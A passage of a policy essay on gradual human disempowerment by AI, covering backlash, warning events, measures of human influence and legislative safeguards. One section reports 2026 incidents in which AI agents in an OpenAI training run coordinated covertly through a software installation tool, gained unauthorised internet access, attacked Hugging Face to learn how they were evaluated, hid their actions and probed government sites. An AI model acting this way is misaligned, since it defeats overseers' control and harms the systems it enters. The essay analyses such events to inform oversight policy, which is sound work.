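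In the same way, people might organise against AI because of what they expect it to do. Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity". A "technological singularity" is a threshold beyond which AI would advance explosively and transform society. A social singularity would be a break in the life of a society caused by the expectation of this threshold, and it could happen long before AI reached it. The reaction would have to be strong enough to redirect AI development, so ordinary protests and regulatory delays would not qualify. It might even stop the technology from arriving, which would make the prediction that provoked it false.

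Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and won some limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička expects resistance to grow because many of the workers under threat today are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also imagines an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and incomes depend on the AI industry.

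These cases show that workers can mobilise over lost livelihoods even if no machine has malfunctioned. Slow change doesn't rule this out, since the Swing Riots came more than forty years after Andrew Meikle built his threshing machine. But the cases don't show that mobilisation works. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent soldiers against the Luddites, and mechanisation continued. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of both revolts was often short-lived. The cases also don't show how common resistance is, because riots are better recorded than quiet acceptance.

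The government of 1812 also needed thousands of soldiers to restore order. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce that need, and we can't judge from the old revolts whether they are right. Jedlička himself warns that societies have often escaped technological traps in the past but may not be as lucky with AI. He adds that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power and delay change for decades.

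The timing of such a break would also be hard to predict. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupted, apparently without warning. Protesters might still be able to win if this happened after five years, but after thirty the state might no longer need their work.

### The escaped agents of 2026

Several warning events in 2026 were more dramatic. According to an account in Keith's report *Panel* (2026), AI agents in an OpenAI training run between May and July found a way to use a software installation tool as a message board. They coordinated through it, gained unauthorised access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find information about how OpenAI evaluated them. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that investigators later found that nearly 700 agents had taken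 part and had tried to hide what they did.

OpenAI stopped developing its models after the attack became public. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that it did so again in September, within hours of disclosing that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Some had used developer keys to collect data from the Department of Education, though the data turned out to be public. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slowdown.

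Politicians reacted too. By 11 September, senators from both parties had demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, argued for making developers liable, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". The day before the hearing, a campaign group had sued OpenAI to stop its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission.

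The response since then has been busy but mild. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days and that training resumed on 1 October. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that a new federal task force told AI companies in mid-October to report incidents. The government may let the industry set up its own body for safety standards, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).

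On 12 November, members of the task force discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the law behind such information-sharing was due to expire the following month. IBTimes UK adds that the administration had still not announced any mandatory reporting. But four months is too short to call the warning a failure. The drug law took eleven months from the withdrawal of thalidomide, even though Kefauver had already written a bill. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and may demand more.

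President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" in September. He later said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Senators at the hearing disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why a warning event might do little to slow such a race. In its model, a disaster hurts both competitors, whoever causes it.

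Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth nothing, with a 10% chance of disaster whoever wins. If a disaster would do 50 worth of harm to each side, the winner can expect 95 and the loser −5. If a warning event convinces both sides that the harm would be 500, the winner can expect 50 and the loser −50. Winning is still better by 100, so neither side has any more reason to hold back. If each side believes its own AI is safer than its rival's, the warning gives it a reason to hurry. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a warning event helps only if it is severe enough to bring changes in what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance through liability. A more frightening disaster could also make both sides more willing to stop together. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information on AI dangers,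 but this was far from an agreement to stop.

### Do warnings about misbehaviour lead to remedies for lost influence?

Slower signals got much less attention. In August 2025 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues reported that employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen behind that of their peers, and their update a year later still found a gap. None of the pauses, hearings and task forces described above was a response to these findings. The comparison is not quite fair, since a gap in one age group's employment is less urgent than 700 agents attacking a company and would be an odd reason to halt a training run. These differences also make such a signal easy to put off, as does the difficulty of identifying the cause. A graduate who doesn't get an interview can't tell whether AI was the reason, whereas Hugging Face knew that something had attacked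 it.

Even the attacks often came to light slowly. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI and other companies disclosed some of them weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If companies can overlook break-ins, they are even less likely to notice when their staff stop questioning an AI system's advice.

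The remedies under discussion deal with AI that escapes, attacks or helps a criminal. The Justice Department's new task force pursues foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan plans hearings because four popular chatbots gave government testers information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. People can lose influence without any of this happening. Even under a strict duty to report every incident, the benefits agency could have gone through all five stages of its handover without filing a report.

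Liability law would miss the same harm. A lawyer at the panel that Keith covered explained that a negligence claim generally requires a failure to take reasonable care and a legally recognised injury that resulted from it. A voter whom the government can safely ignore because it no longer needs her work has no such injury. The panel also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on compensation for nuclear accidents, but insurance pays out after an accident, and a gradual loss of control might not involve one.

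Some of these remedies could still help indirectly. If courts treated a lack of human review as negligence, a lender that had dismissed its reviewers might face large damages, which would reduce its advantage over careful competitors. Incident reports could help officials understand AI systems well enough to regulate other uses of them. A company that has stopped training twice would also find it harder to claim that stopping is impossible.

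Fixing misbehaviour can also speed up delegation. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the company repaired the flaws they found. This was a sensible precaution, but if such repairs make AI agents more reliable, a hospital or ministry has one less reason to keep a person in charge of them. Frightening incidents may slow delegation for a while, but responding to them successfully would remove the fear that slowed it.

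Reformers who want to use the next warning event to protect human influence could learn from Kefauver. The rule that drugs must work became law because he had a bill ready and the rule was related closely enough to the disaster to seem part of the response. After another attack by AI agents, Congress might accept a requirement that companies and agencies keep enough trained staff to run essential services without AI, since they would need those staff whenever they had to shut a system down. A plan for sharing the income from AI would be much harder to present as a response to an attack, and Congress might drop it, as it dropped Kefauver's provisions on prices.

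## Measuring human influence and using it to set the pace

A government could also tie the pace of AI to a measurement before any disaster happens. Several European countries already link the retirement age to life expectancy, so that the age rises without a new political fight each time. A pacing signal would similarly be a measured quantity whose changes, by prior agreement, slow or permit further development of AI or delegation to it.

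To be useful, the signal has to track people's influence and not just their use of AI. In the benefits agency, a measure of use would have reached 100% while caseworkers still decided every claim, and stayed there as they lost control. The signal also has to change while people can still reverse the loss, which for the agency means before its experienced caseworkers retire. It has to resist manipulation by organisations that would lose money in a slowdown. Everyone also has to know beforehand which reading leads to which response. Otherwise people will argue about whether each bad reading is bad enough to require a response, which was the problem with Anthropic's ambiguous thresholds.

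No existing measure meets all four requirements. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) find no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. Kulveit and colleagues list candidate measures for the economy, politics and culture. Statisticians already publish some of these, but nobody yet knows how to collect others.

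### Pay, output and jobs

The labour share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It matters for influence because institutions have a reason to look after people whose work they need. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) has figures for American nonfarm businesses going back to 1947. The latest, for the third quarter of 2026, is 53.0%, the lowest on record, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Commerce Department divides employees' pay by the income of the whole economy, which gives 49.6% for the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of around 60% comes from a third series, so anyone setting a trigger would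 have to say which series it uses.

Many things besides AI affect the labour share. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) gives the bureau's figure for early 2000 as 63.9%. Index values in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED series *Nonfarm Business Sector* imply that it had fallen to a little over 54% by autumn 2023. Nearly nine-tenths of the fall therefore happened before many firms used generative AI. GDN Online (2026) attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, thinks AI at least partly caused the latest fall. He may be right, but the labour share alone can't show this, because it falls both when an insurer replaces its clerks with AI and when a chip maker earns record profits from selling to AI companies.

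No single firm can do much to change the labour share, which is one of its strengths as a measure, but governments have more opportunity to interfere. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. If a low labour share could halt a profitable industry, the statisticians who produce the figure would need better protection than the bureau's head had.

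Employment in particular groups may change sooner than the national total. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues put the employment gap between 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs and their peers at 19%. Earlier over-hiring at technology companies and other causes could explain part of that gap, and the title of their August 2026 update begins "No Widespread Displacement". Junior employees have little say in how a company is run, so their absence changes few decisions now. It matters more for later oversight, because a firm that hires no juniors this year will have fewer experienced reviewers in ten years.

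Kulveit and colleagues would add an AI share of GDP, separate from labour and capital. National accounts have no such category. Suppose a law firm pays an AI company $1 million a year for work that used to cost it $10 million in salaries. A statistician could defend either figure as AI's contribution. The lower one is easier to find because it is the AI company's revenue, but it would become misleading over time. If the company cut its prices by 90% and customers then used three times as much AI, its revenue would fall by 70% while AI did three times the work.

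*The Agentic Economy* (2026) concludes that no single indicator can capture AI's economic role, because the relevant figures are spread across separate statistics on investment, adoption, robots, electricity and jobs. It recommends reading them together. That would give a fuller picture, but a trigger for changing the pace of AI's introduction also needs a rule for what to do when investment rises sharply and employment barely changes.

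The most regular American figure on AI adoption comes from the Census Bureau, which asks a large sample of firms whether they have recently used AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The figure doesn't measure how much firms hand over to AI, so a bakery that writes its adverts with AI counts the same as an insurer that lets AI settle claims. It also wouldn't change if that insurer then dismissed all its claims handlers.

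### Who makes the decisions

Kulveit and colleagues suggest two measures that would be more direct: the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Companies don't normally publish these figures, and many couldn't work them out, because a manager who signs an AI-written plan will usually record the decision as her own.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of task AI has authority over. An organisation could collect all of these from its ordinary records. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If reviewers used to reject 5% of an AI system's decisions and now reject 1%, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Knowing how long they spend on each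 decision would help to show which.

The closest thing to a published measure of delegation comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's own AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate would be distorted if those models tend to overrate or underrate AI's part in a project. Outside researchers could test this by having people rate a random sample of the same projects. The share also rose so quickly that a regulator who checked once a year could have seen a figure near zero at one visit and about a quarter at the next. If a high figure triggered a slowdown, the company would also have a reason to define "leads" more narrowly.

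Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. The measures describe decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. The measures are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

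Counting minimal coalitions can reveal more than counting seats. Suppose a planning committee has five members and decides by majority vote. Any three members can approve an application, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten coalitions consists entirely of people, but the AI systems still need at least one person's vote. If they take a third seat, no coalition consists entirely of people and one consists entirely of AI systems. The human share of seats has fallen from 60% to 40%, but people can no longer approve an application without an AI system's vote, and the AI systems can approve one even if both people object.

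AI could also gain influence without taking a seat, for example by shaping which options reach the people who decide. Moon and Boudreaux call this "agenda control". If software rejected nine applications in ten before the committee met, all five members could be human and still have little influence over what gets built. Most organisations also don't decide by formal votes. A researcher applying these measures to the benefits agency would first have to find out whose agreement each decision really required, which the agency's written rules would not reliably show.

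### Laws, popular culture and personal relationships

For politics, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. Researchers can count words, exceptions and cross-references in laws going back many decades. But tax law was too complicated for most taxpayers long before AI could draft any of it, and AI can also explain difficult laws to people. A simple law can also give AI more control than a complex one. For example, "The agency's AI system shall decide who qualifies" has eight words and no exceptions. A more revealing test would give people a real question, such as whether they qualify for a benefit, and see how many could answer it from the text without AI.

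Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how much democratic procedures still influence what governments do. The last of these comes closest to measuring human influence directly. However, national elections are years apart, and a policy may change after an election for unrelated reasons. It could therefore take several elections to show that voting no longer affects policy, and by then voters might have little bargaining power left.

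For culture, they suggest measuring the share of widely consumed content that people mainly created. There are no official statistics on this. Researchers can run detection software on samples of popular articles, but its accuracy changes as AI improves. If AI writes 10% of the articles, software that flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the articles by people will report an AI share of 13.5%. If AI's true share then doubles to 20%, but newer models write so naturally that the software flags only 40% of AI articles, the reported share falls to 12%. Even a perfect count would not measure the influence of the recommendation systems that choose which articles, songs and videos people see.

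Kulveit and colleagues also want to know how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become. *Who's in Charge* gives some evidence of this from Claude's conversations. Some users repeatedly asked for ready-made romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and the AI told them how long to wait before replying. Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Such measures reflect influence much better than a count of users does, but they depend on a company's willingness to study its own customers and publish the results. They also cover only one assistant, so a fall in these measures could mean that the most dependent users had moved to a competitor.

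### Why use is a poor guide to influence

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If programmers let AI write all their code, they may lose control of what they are building, or they may build things they could never have managed alone, but an adoption figure would be 100% in both cases. The post also argues that a tool empowers an artist if it lets her realise a particular vision, whereas prompting current image generators is more like curating. One reader replied that the piano lets people compose music they could never produce with their voices.

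Kulveit and colleagues treat how to measure human influence as an open research question, and the forum post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews and other social science. Two architects' offices, for example, might both use AI for every drawing. At the first, an architect decides how light should enter a building, predicts what the AI will do with her instructions and makes it try again when it gets the staircase wrong. At the second, the architect picks the best of five designs and can't explain why the staircase is where it is. A researcher who spent a week at each office could tell them apart by asking each architect to describe the last proposal she rejected, predict how the AI would respond to a change in the site, and sketch an alternative without its help.

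Self-reports are easier to collect but less reliable. In a small workplace survey, *I started with a workplace question*, daily users of AI reported the strongest dependence, including deference to its answers and difficulty working alone. This doesn't show that frequent use causes dependence, since people who find a task difficult may turn to AI more often. People may also under-report the problem, since users in *Who's in Charge* gave above-average ratings to the conversations most likely to disempower them.

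The post also suggests sending overseers examples they ought to flag and checking whether they do, as the benefits agency could with its reviewers. The result would be a single number that is fairly hard to fake, if someone outside the agency chose the examples. A commenter points out that this mostly tests for failures that are expected and easy to stage. It would miss a reviewer who notices a mistake but says nothing because she fears legal liability, or an agency that takes six months to act on what its reviewers report.

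Field studies take months, so they can't provide a new reading every quarter. Statistics that are easy to collect could help decide where to send researchers. For example, if AI use in hospitals rose by ten percentage points in a year, a regulator could commission visits to twenty hospitals, and slow further delegation only if doctors there had stopped questioning the AI's advice. This would avoid punishing hospitals for using AI well. It would also delay any response by perhaps a year, which might be acceptable in a thirty-year transition but not in a five-year one.

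### Attempts at an index

Several groups have tried to combine such measures. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed several emerging projects in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin. One was a Gradual Disempowerment Index, intended to track how much agency people are losing. The aim is right, but the index would still need a way to measure that loss.

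Storm's more modest online dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers indicators of AI's influence across economic, cultural and social systems, alongside recent news. This could help people notice changes they would otherwise come across one at a time. But AI's influence can rise without people's influence falling. If a minister used AI to read all 40,000 replies to a public consultation instead of a summary of 200 of them, AI would have a larger role in government, and so might the people who replied.

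The most detailed design dates from 2025 and is still a framework without any readings. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose measuring the power that four groups have over one another: universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments. They define one group's power over another by six quantities:

- its resources, such as money or data;
- the means by which it can use them;
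- which of the other group's actions it can affect;
- how much more or less likely it can make those actions;
- what it costs to exert the influence;
- what it costs the other group to comply.

Four groups have twelve such relationships, which makes 72 quantities to estimate. Kim and colleagues would settle the details with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers stabilise. Anonymity matters because a professor or an executive might otherwise intimidate a campaigner.

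They are sceptical of giving anyone's total power as a single number, because different kinds of power may not be comparable. Keeping the measures separate avoids a misleading total but makes the index harder to use as a trigger, since someone would have to decide whether a gain in money outweighs a loss in legal authority. Their definition also treats power as a relation among human actors. The index could therefore show technology companies gaining power over governments, but if executives gradually lost control of their own companies to AI, it would count the AI's power as belonging to the executives.

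### Testing one trigger on past data

The labour share, at least, has a long record, so we can check how a trigger based on it would have behaved. Suppose regulators agree to slow approvals for delegating new decisions to AI whenever the labour share has fallen by at least two percentage points in two years. They might, for instance, stop granting permission for AI to refuse benefits or loans without human review. This leaves open who could enforce the rule. The table shows the rule applied to the Commerce Department's measure, using annual values from FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* and the latest quarterly figure from Main Street Independent.

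| Period | Labour share at the start | Labour share at the end | Change in points | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 to 1931 | 49.5% | 52.3% | +2.8 | No |
| 1933 to 1935 | 52.6% | 50.6% | −2.0 | Yes |
| 2020 to 2022 | 54.6% | 52.2% | −2.4 | Yes |
| 2023 to 2025 | 51.5% | 50.9% | −0.6 | No |
| 2024 to third quarter of 2026 | 51.4% | 49.6% | −1.8 | Not yet |

Both alarms are false, because AI did not exist in 1935 and was doing far too little work in 2022 to have moved the national figure. Each alarm followed an economic shock. Profits often fall faster than pay in a slump, which raises the labour share, and then rebound in the recovery, which lowers it again. A rule that also permitted more delegation when the share rose would have made matters worse by relaxing controls between 1929 and 1932, when millions of people were losing their jobs.

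The years 1929 to 1942 and 2018 to 2025 provide 18 two-year comparisons, and the rule applies in two of them. Both periods were unusually turbulent, so calmer decades may have produced fewer false alarms. But each false alarm would delay useful delegation for a year or more, and after the second, many people would stop taking the rule seriously.

The present reading is close to the limit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure has fallen less than the Commerce Department's. It fell by about 1.5 percentage points in the two years to the third quarter of 2026, converted from the yearly changes listed in FRED. Neither measure has fallen by two points, though a small revision could change that. The bureau first put the labour share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.8%, but its November index values, also in FRED, imply about 53.4%. That 0.6-point revision is almost a third of the drop the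 rule requires, so regulators could halt approvals in one quarter and learn in the next that they should not have.

Regulators could make the rule stricter to avoid false alarms. It would not have applied in 1935 or 2022 if it had required a fall of 2.5 points, or if it had required the share to be at a record low. But the record-low version would also not apply to the fall that has brought the share to 49.6%, its lowest point in almost a century, because that is still slightly above its 1929 level. Regulators could instead require that firms' use of AI was rising at the same time. That would rule out 1935 but few future cases, because AI use is likely to rise in most years whatever happens to pay.

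A more serious weakness is that the rule responds to the speed of a loss, so it can miss a large loss that happens slowly. Suppose AI reduces the labour share from 53% to 26%. If this happens steadily over five years, the share drops by 5.4 points a year, and the rule applies within five months. If it takes thirty years, the share drops by 0.9 points a year, or 1.8 points in two years, and the rule never applies. The bureau's measure has already declined slowly, falling by almost 11 points between early 2000 and the third quarter of 2026, an average of only about 0.8 points every two years.

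Regulators could correct this by adding a fixed reference point. If they also had to act whenever the share fell five points below its 2025 level, they would catch the thirty-year decline in its sixth year. They would then have to resist pressure to update the reference point. A government that reset it to the current level every five years, perhaps to keep statistics up to date, would again be measuring only recent change, and the share could fall by 4.5 points each time without requiring regulators to act.

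### When the labour share holds steady

People could lose most of their influence without any fall in the labour share. Imagine a country where workers receive 53 of every 100 dollars of income. Soldiers, police and officials earn 6 of the 53, and other workers earn 47. Over twenty years, the government replaces nearly all of its soldiers, police and officials with AI, and their combined pay drops to 1. Meanwhile, an ageing population spends more on human nurses and carers, so other workers' pay rises to 52. The labour share stays at 53% throughout. But the government no longer needs many people who could refuse an order, and a strike by nurses would hurt patients far more than it would hurt the government.

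The share could also stay the same while a small group received more of it. The salaries and bonuses of a few thousand executives and AI engineers count as labour income. If their pay rose from 5 to 30 of the 53 dollars, everyone else's would fall from 48 to 23, and a trigger based on the total would not go off.

Laws that protect jobs could hide a third kind of loss. Suppose parliament forbids the benefits agency from dismissing any of its 600 caseworkers, but lets AI decide the claims. The caseworkers keep their salaries, but their job is now to explain the AI's decisions to claimants by phone. The labour share and an employment survey would both count them the same as when they made the decisions.

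To detect losses like these, someone would have to test directly whether people could take the decisions back. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as the military and critical infrastructure. An outside examiner could give the caseworkers 100 real files without the AI's recommendations and compare their decisions with an independent panel's. If they matched the panel on 90 files in the first year but only 60 in the tenth, the agency would have a warning that national statistics could not provide. The army and the police would need a different test that measured how much a government could do if its own staff refused to help, though few governments would volunteer for it.

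## Safeguards that extra time could be used to build

If the caseworkers failed such a test, parliament would know that they could no longer go back to making the decisions themselves, but it would still need some way to keep people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues list some safeguards that limit what AI systems may do and others that give people better ways to influence institutions. They expect the limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more value a limit gives up, the more a company gains by getting round it, and a country that keeps its limits may fall behind countries that don't. Extra years are more useful if people use them to build something that lasts, so it matters how long each safeguard takes to build and how it is likely to fail.

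### Limits on what AI may decide and own

A law can reserve certain decisions for people. If only a police officer may order an arrest, a government that wants to arrest its critics has to find officers willing to order it. A legislature can pass such a law within a year or two, though it may take much longer to train enough people to make these decisions without AI.

A law requiring a person to make a decision fails as a safeguard if the person merely signs whatever the AI system proposes. It also leads to more avoidable mistakes as AI improves. If doctors misread five scans in 100 and AI misreads one, a law that makes doctors decide leaves four more patients in every 100 with a wrong diagnosis. Legislators could prevent most of these mistakes by reserving for people only the decisions that somebody might need to refuse on grounds of conscience. They might let AI read the scans but leave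 arrests, evictions, the use of force and changes to election rules to people.

Legislators could also keep AI systems from owning assets or trading on their own account, so that no AI system could outbid people for land or energy with its own money. This would be quick, because AI systems can't legally own property now and legislators would only have to leave the law alone. But AI systems may run companies, which can own property. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, accepts that successful AI-run corporations would accumulate resources, but argues that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, that governments can redistribute them, and that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's political power to weaken during the same years.

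A ban on AI systems owning property might even backfire. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI systems that work within human laws and contracts to outcompete those that work outside them, provided the constraints aren't too onerous. If he is right, an AI system that could never own anything would have less to gain from staying within the law.

### Sharing the income and the ownership

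Taxes can slow the replacement of workers. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), drawing on the economist Daron Acemoglu, recommends taxing labour and capital equally so that employers don't automate merely to save tax. Suppose an employer pays a clerk 50,000 a year plus 10,000 in payroll taxes, and an untaxed AI system would do the same work for 55,000. The employer saves 5,000 by replacing the clerk, although the AI system costs more before tax. Taxing the AI system at the same 20% rate raises its cost to 66,000, and the clerk keeps her job. But if the price of the AI system falls to 5,000, it would take a tax of 1,100% to match the clerk's cost of 60,000.

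Once AI is that cheap, the main use of a tax is to raise money for people who have lost their wages. Parliament can change a tax rate in a single budget, but where companies can move their AI profits abroad, a high rate will last only if other countries adopt similar ones. Money may also not be enough. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why welfare payments have failed to stop workers displaced by technology from drifting towards populist parties. Work gives people more than wages, though the paper leaves open how many jobs provide status or a sense of purpose.

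Shares in AI companies could give people a more secure income than welfare payments. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains why ownership matters so much if AI replaces labour. The ability to work is spread naturally across a population because nobody can accumulate other people's brains. Ownership of capital is much more concentrated, and ownership of AI services is more concentrated still. An essay in TIME, *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, therefore argues for giving everyone a share in AI.

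A long transition would allow more time to build public ownership of AI companies. If a law transferred 2% of the shares of every large AI company to the public each year, people would own 10% after five years and 60% after thirty. But they might not keep their shares. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and managers and a few rich investors gained control of much of the country's industry. A government could prevent this by holding the shares in a public fund, but then officials would cast the shareholder votes.

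### Giving people a faster voice

An AI delegate is an AI system that represents one person. It might read a 900-page planning proposal overnight, notice that a new road would cut its user off from her doctor, and object on her behalf. Kulveit and colleagues suggest delegates because such systems could keep up with the AI that companies and ministries use. Developers could build early versions from existing models, but it would take years to learn whether delegates really represent their users, especially when a user hasn't made up her mind.

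An AI delegate fails if it persuades its user instead of representing her. If ten million delegates run on one company's model, a slight bias in that model pushes all their users' opinions in the same direction. Even a perfect delegate can do little for a user who has nothing to bargain with, such as a tenant whose landlord would rather have the flat empty.

Governments could also make democracy faster. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues for this partly because AI-enabled platforms change pay, hiring and performance monitoring before workers can organise a response. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher doubts that new laws alone could restrain a government with superintelligent AI. He wants legislatures and courts to use AI too, so that they can oversee far more of what officials and companies do while people stay in charge. A parliament could hire staff and give them AI tools within one term,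 but changes to how people vote may require a new constitution.

Making decisions faster can also be dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis. He believed the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours. Faster procedures also help people who want to abolish a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues add that direct democracy might not serve citizens better in the long run, because it would expose the state more to harmful cultural changes.

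### When one repair creates another dependence

If a citizen pays 1,000 a month in taxes and receives public services worth 700, the treasury loses 300 a month when she emigrates. If AI then takes over her job and almost everyone else's, the government might tax the AI companies and pay each citizen 2,000 a month, which is more than she used to earn after tax. But the treasury would now save at least 2,000 a month if she emigrated. The government would no longer have a financial reason to keep her, and it could threaten to stop her payments if she protested.

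When people use the state to correct an economy that no longer pays them, they become more dependent on the state, even though it no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. Similarly, restricting AI-made propaganda can give officials power over what people read, and giving voters more direct control over the government can give more power to whoever influences those voters.

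The safeguards differ in how well they would last if the institutions that run them stopped caring about people. A state income would end as soon as the government stopped paying it. Shares that people own directly would probably last longer, because a government would have to confiscate them from millions of owners, but the owners would still need courts to enforce their claims. Limits on AI ownership need regulators willing to apply them, and delegates need a company that keeps them loyal to their users.

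Requiring humans to make certain decisions comes closest to escaping the problem. If a government repeals the law that reserves arrests for police officers, it still needs those officers until it has built and tested a replacement for them, and they can refuse to help with the change. The safeguard therefore gives some people the means to defend it, at least for a while. This works best if the officers are numerous and come from all parts of the population. A small, highly paid force might side with the government.

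Requiring humans to make decisions protects people only if the institution depends on their work. Kulveit and colleagues also propose using taxes on AI to subsidise human participation in important sectors. A subsidy that keeps experienced nurses running a ward preserves their influence, because the hospital would have to close the ward if they left. Subsidising jobs that nobody needs would give people another income from the state, but not this kind of influence.

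### How long laws take

The European Union's AI Act shows how slowly even a willing legislature can build such safeguards. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations begin at different times. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest duties, which include human oversight, apply to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. These duties would therefore cover many decisions about mortgages and public benefits.

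Companies expected the high-risk duties to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The EU said it postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

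California moved faster, but with a much narrower law. The California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), the first "No Robo Bosses Act", dates from December 2024 and would have required a person to review disciplinary and firing decisions made mainly by AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that he called its restrictions "overly broad" and wanted to see first how well forthcoming privacy rules worked. A new bill followed in February 2026, and he signed it on 30 September.

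| | EU duties for high-risk AI | California's ban on AI-only firing |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | April 2021 | December 2024 |
| Final law | In force August 2024 | Signed September 2026 |
| Rules apply from | December 2027 or August 2028 | July 2027 |
| Total time | 6 years 7 months or 7 years 3 months | 2 years 7 months |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could soon bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a law that took as long as the EU's duties for high-risk AI would take effect after about 66 years' worth of progress. The paper compares this to living through a normal century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Slowing AI would give legislators more time to respond to each change.

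Some rules need much less time than others. The AI Act's first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect six months after the Act entered into force. A ban can often work without the detailed technical standards that delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. If time is short, legislators could start by banning AI from making certain decisions and work out how to certify acceptable systems later.

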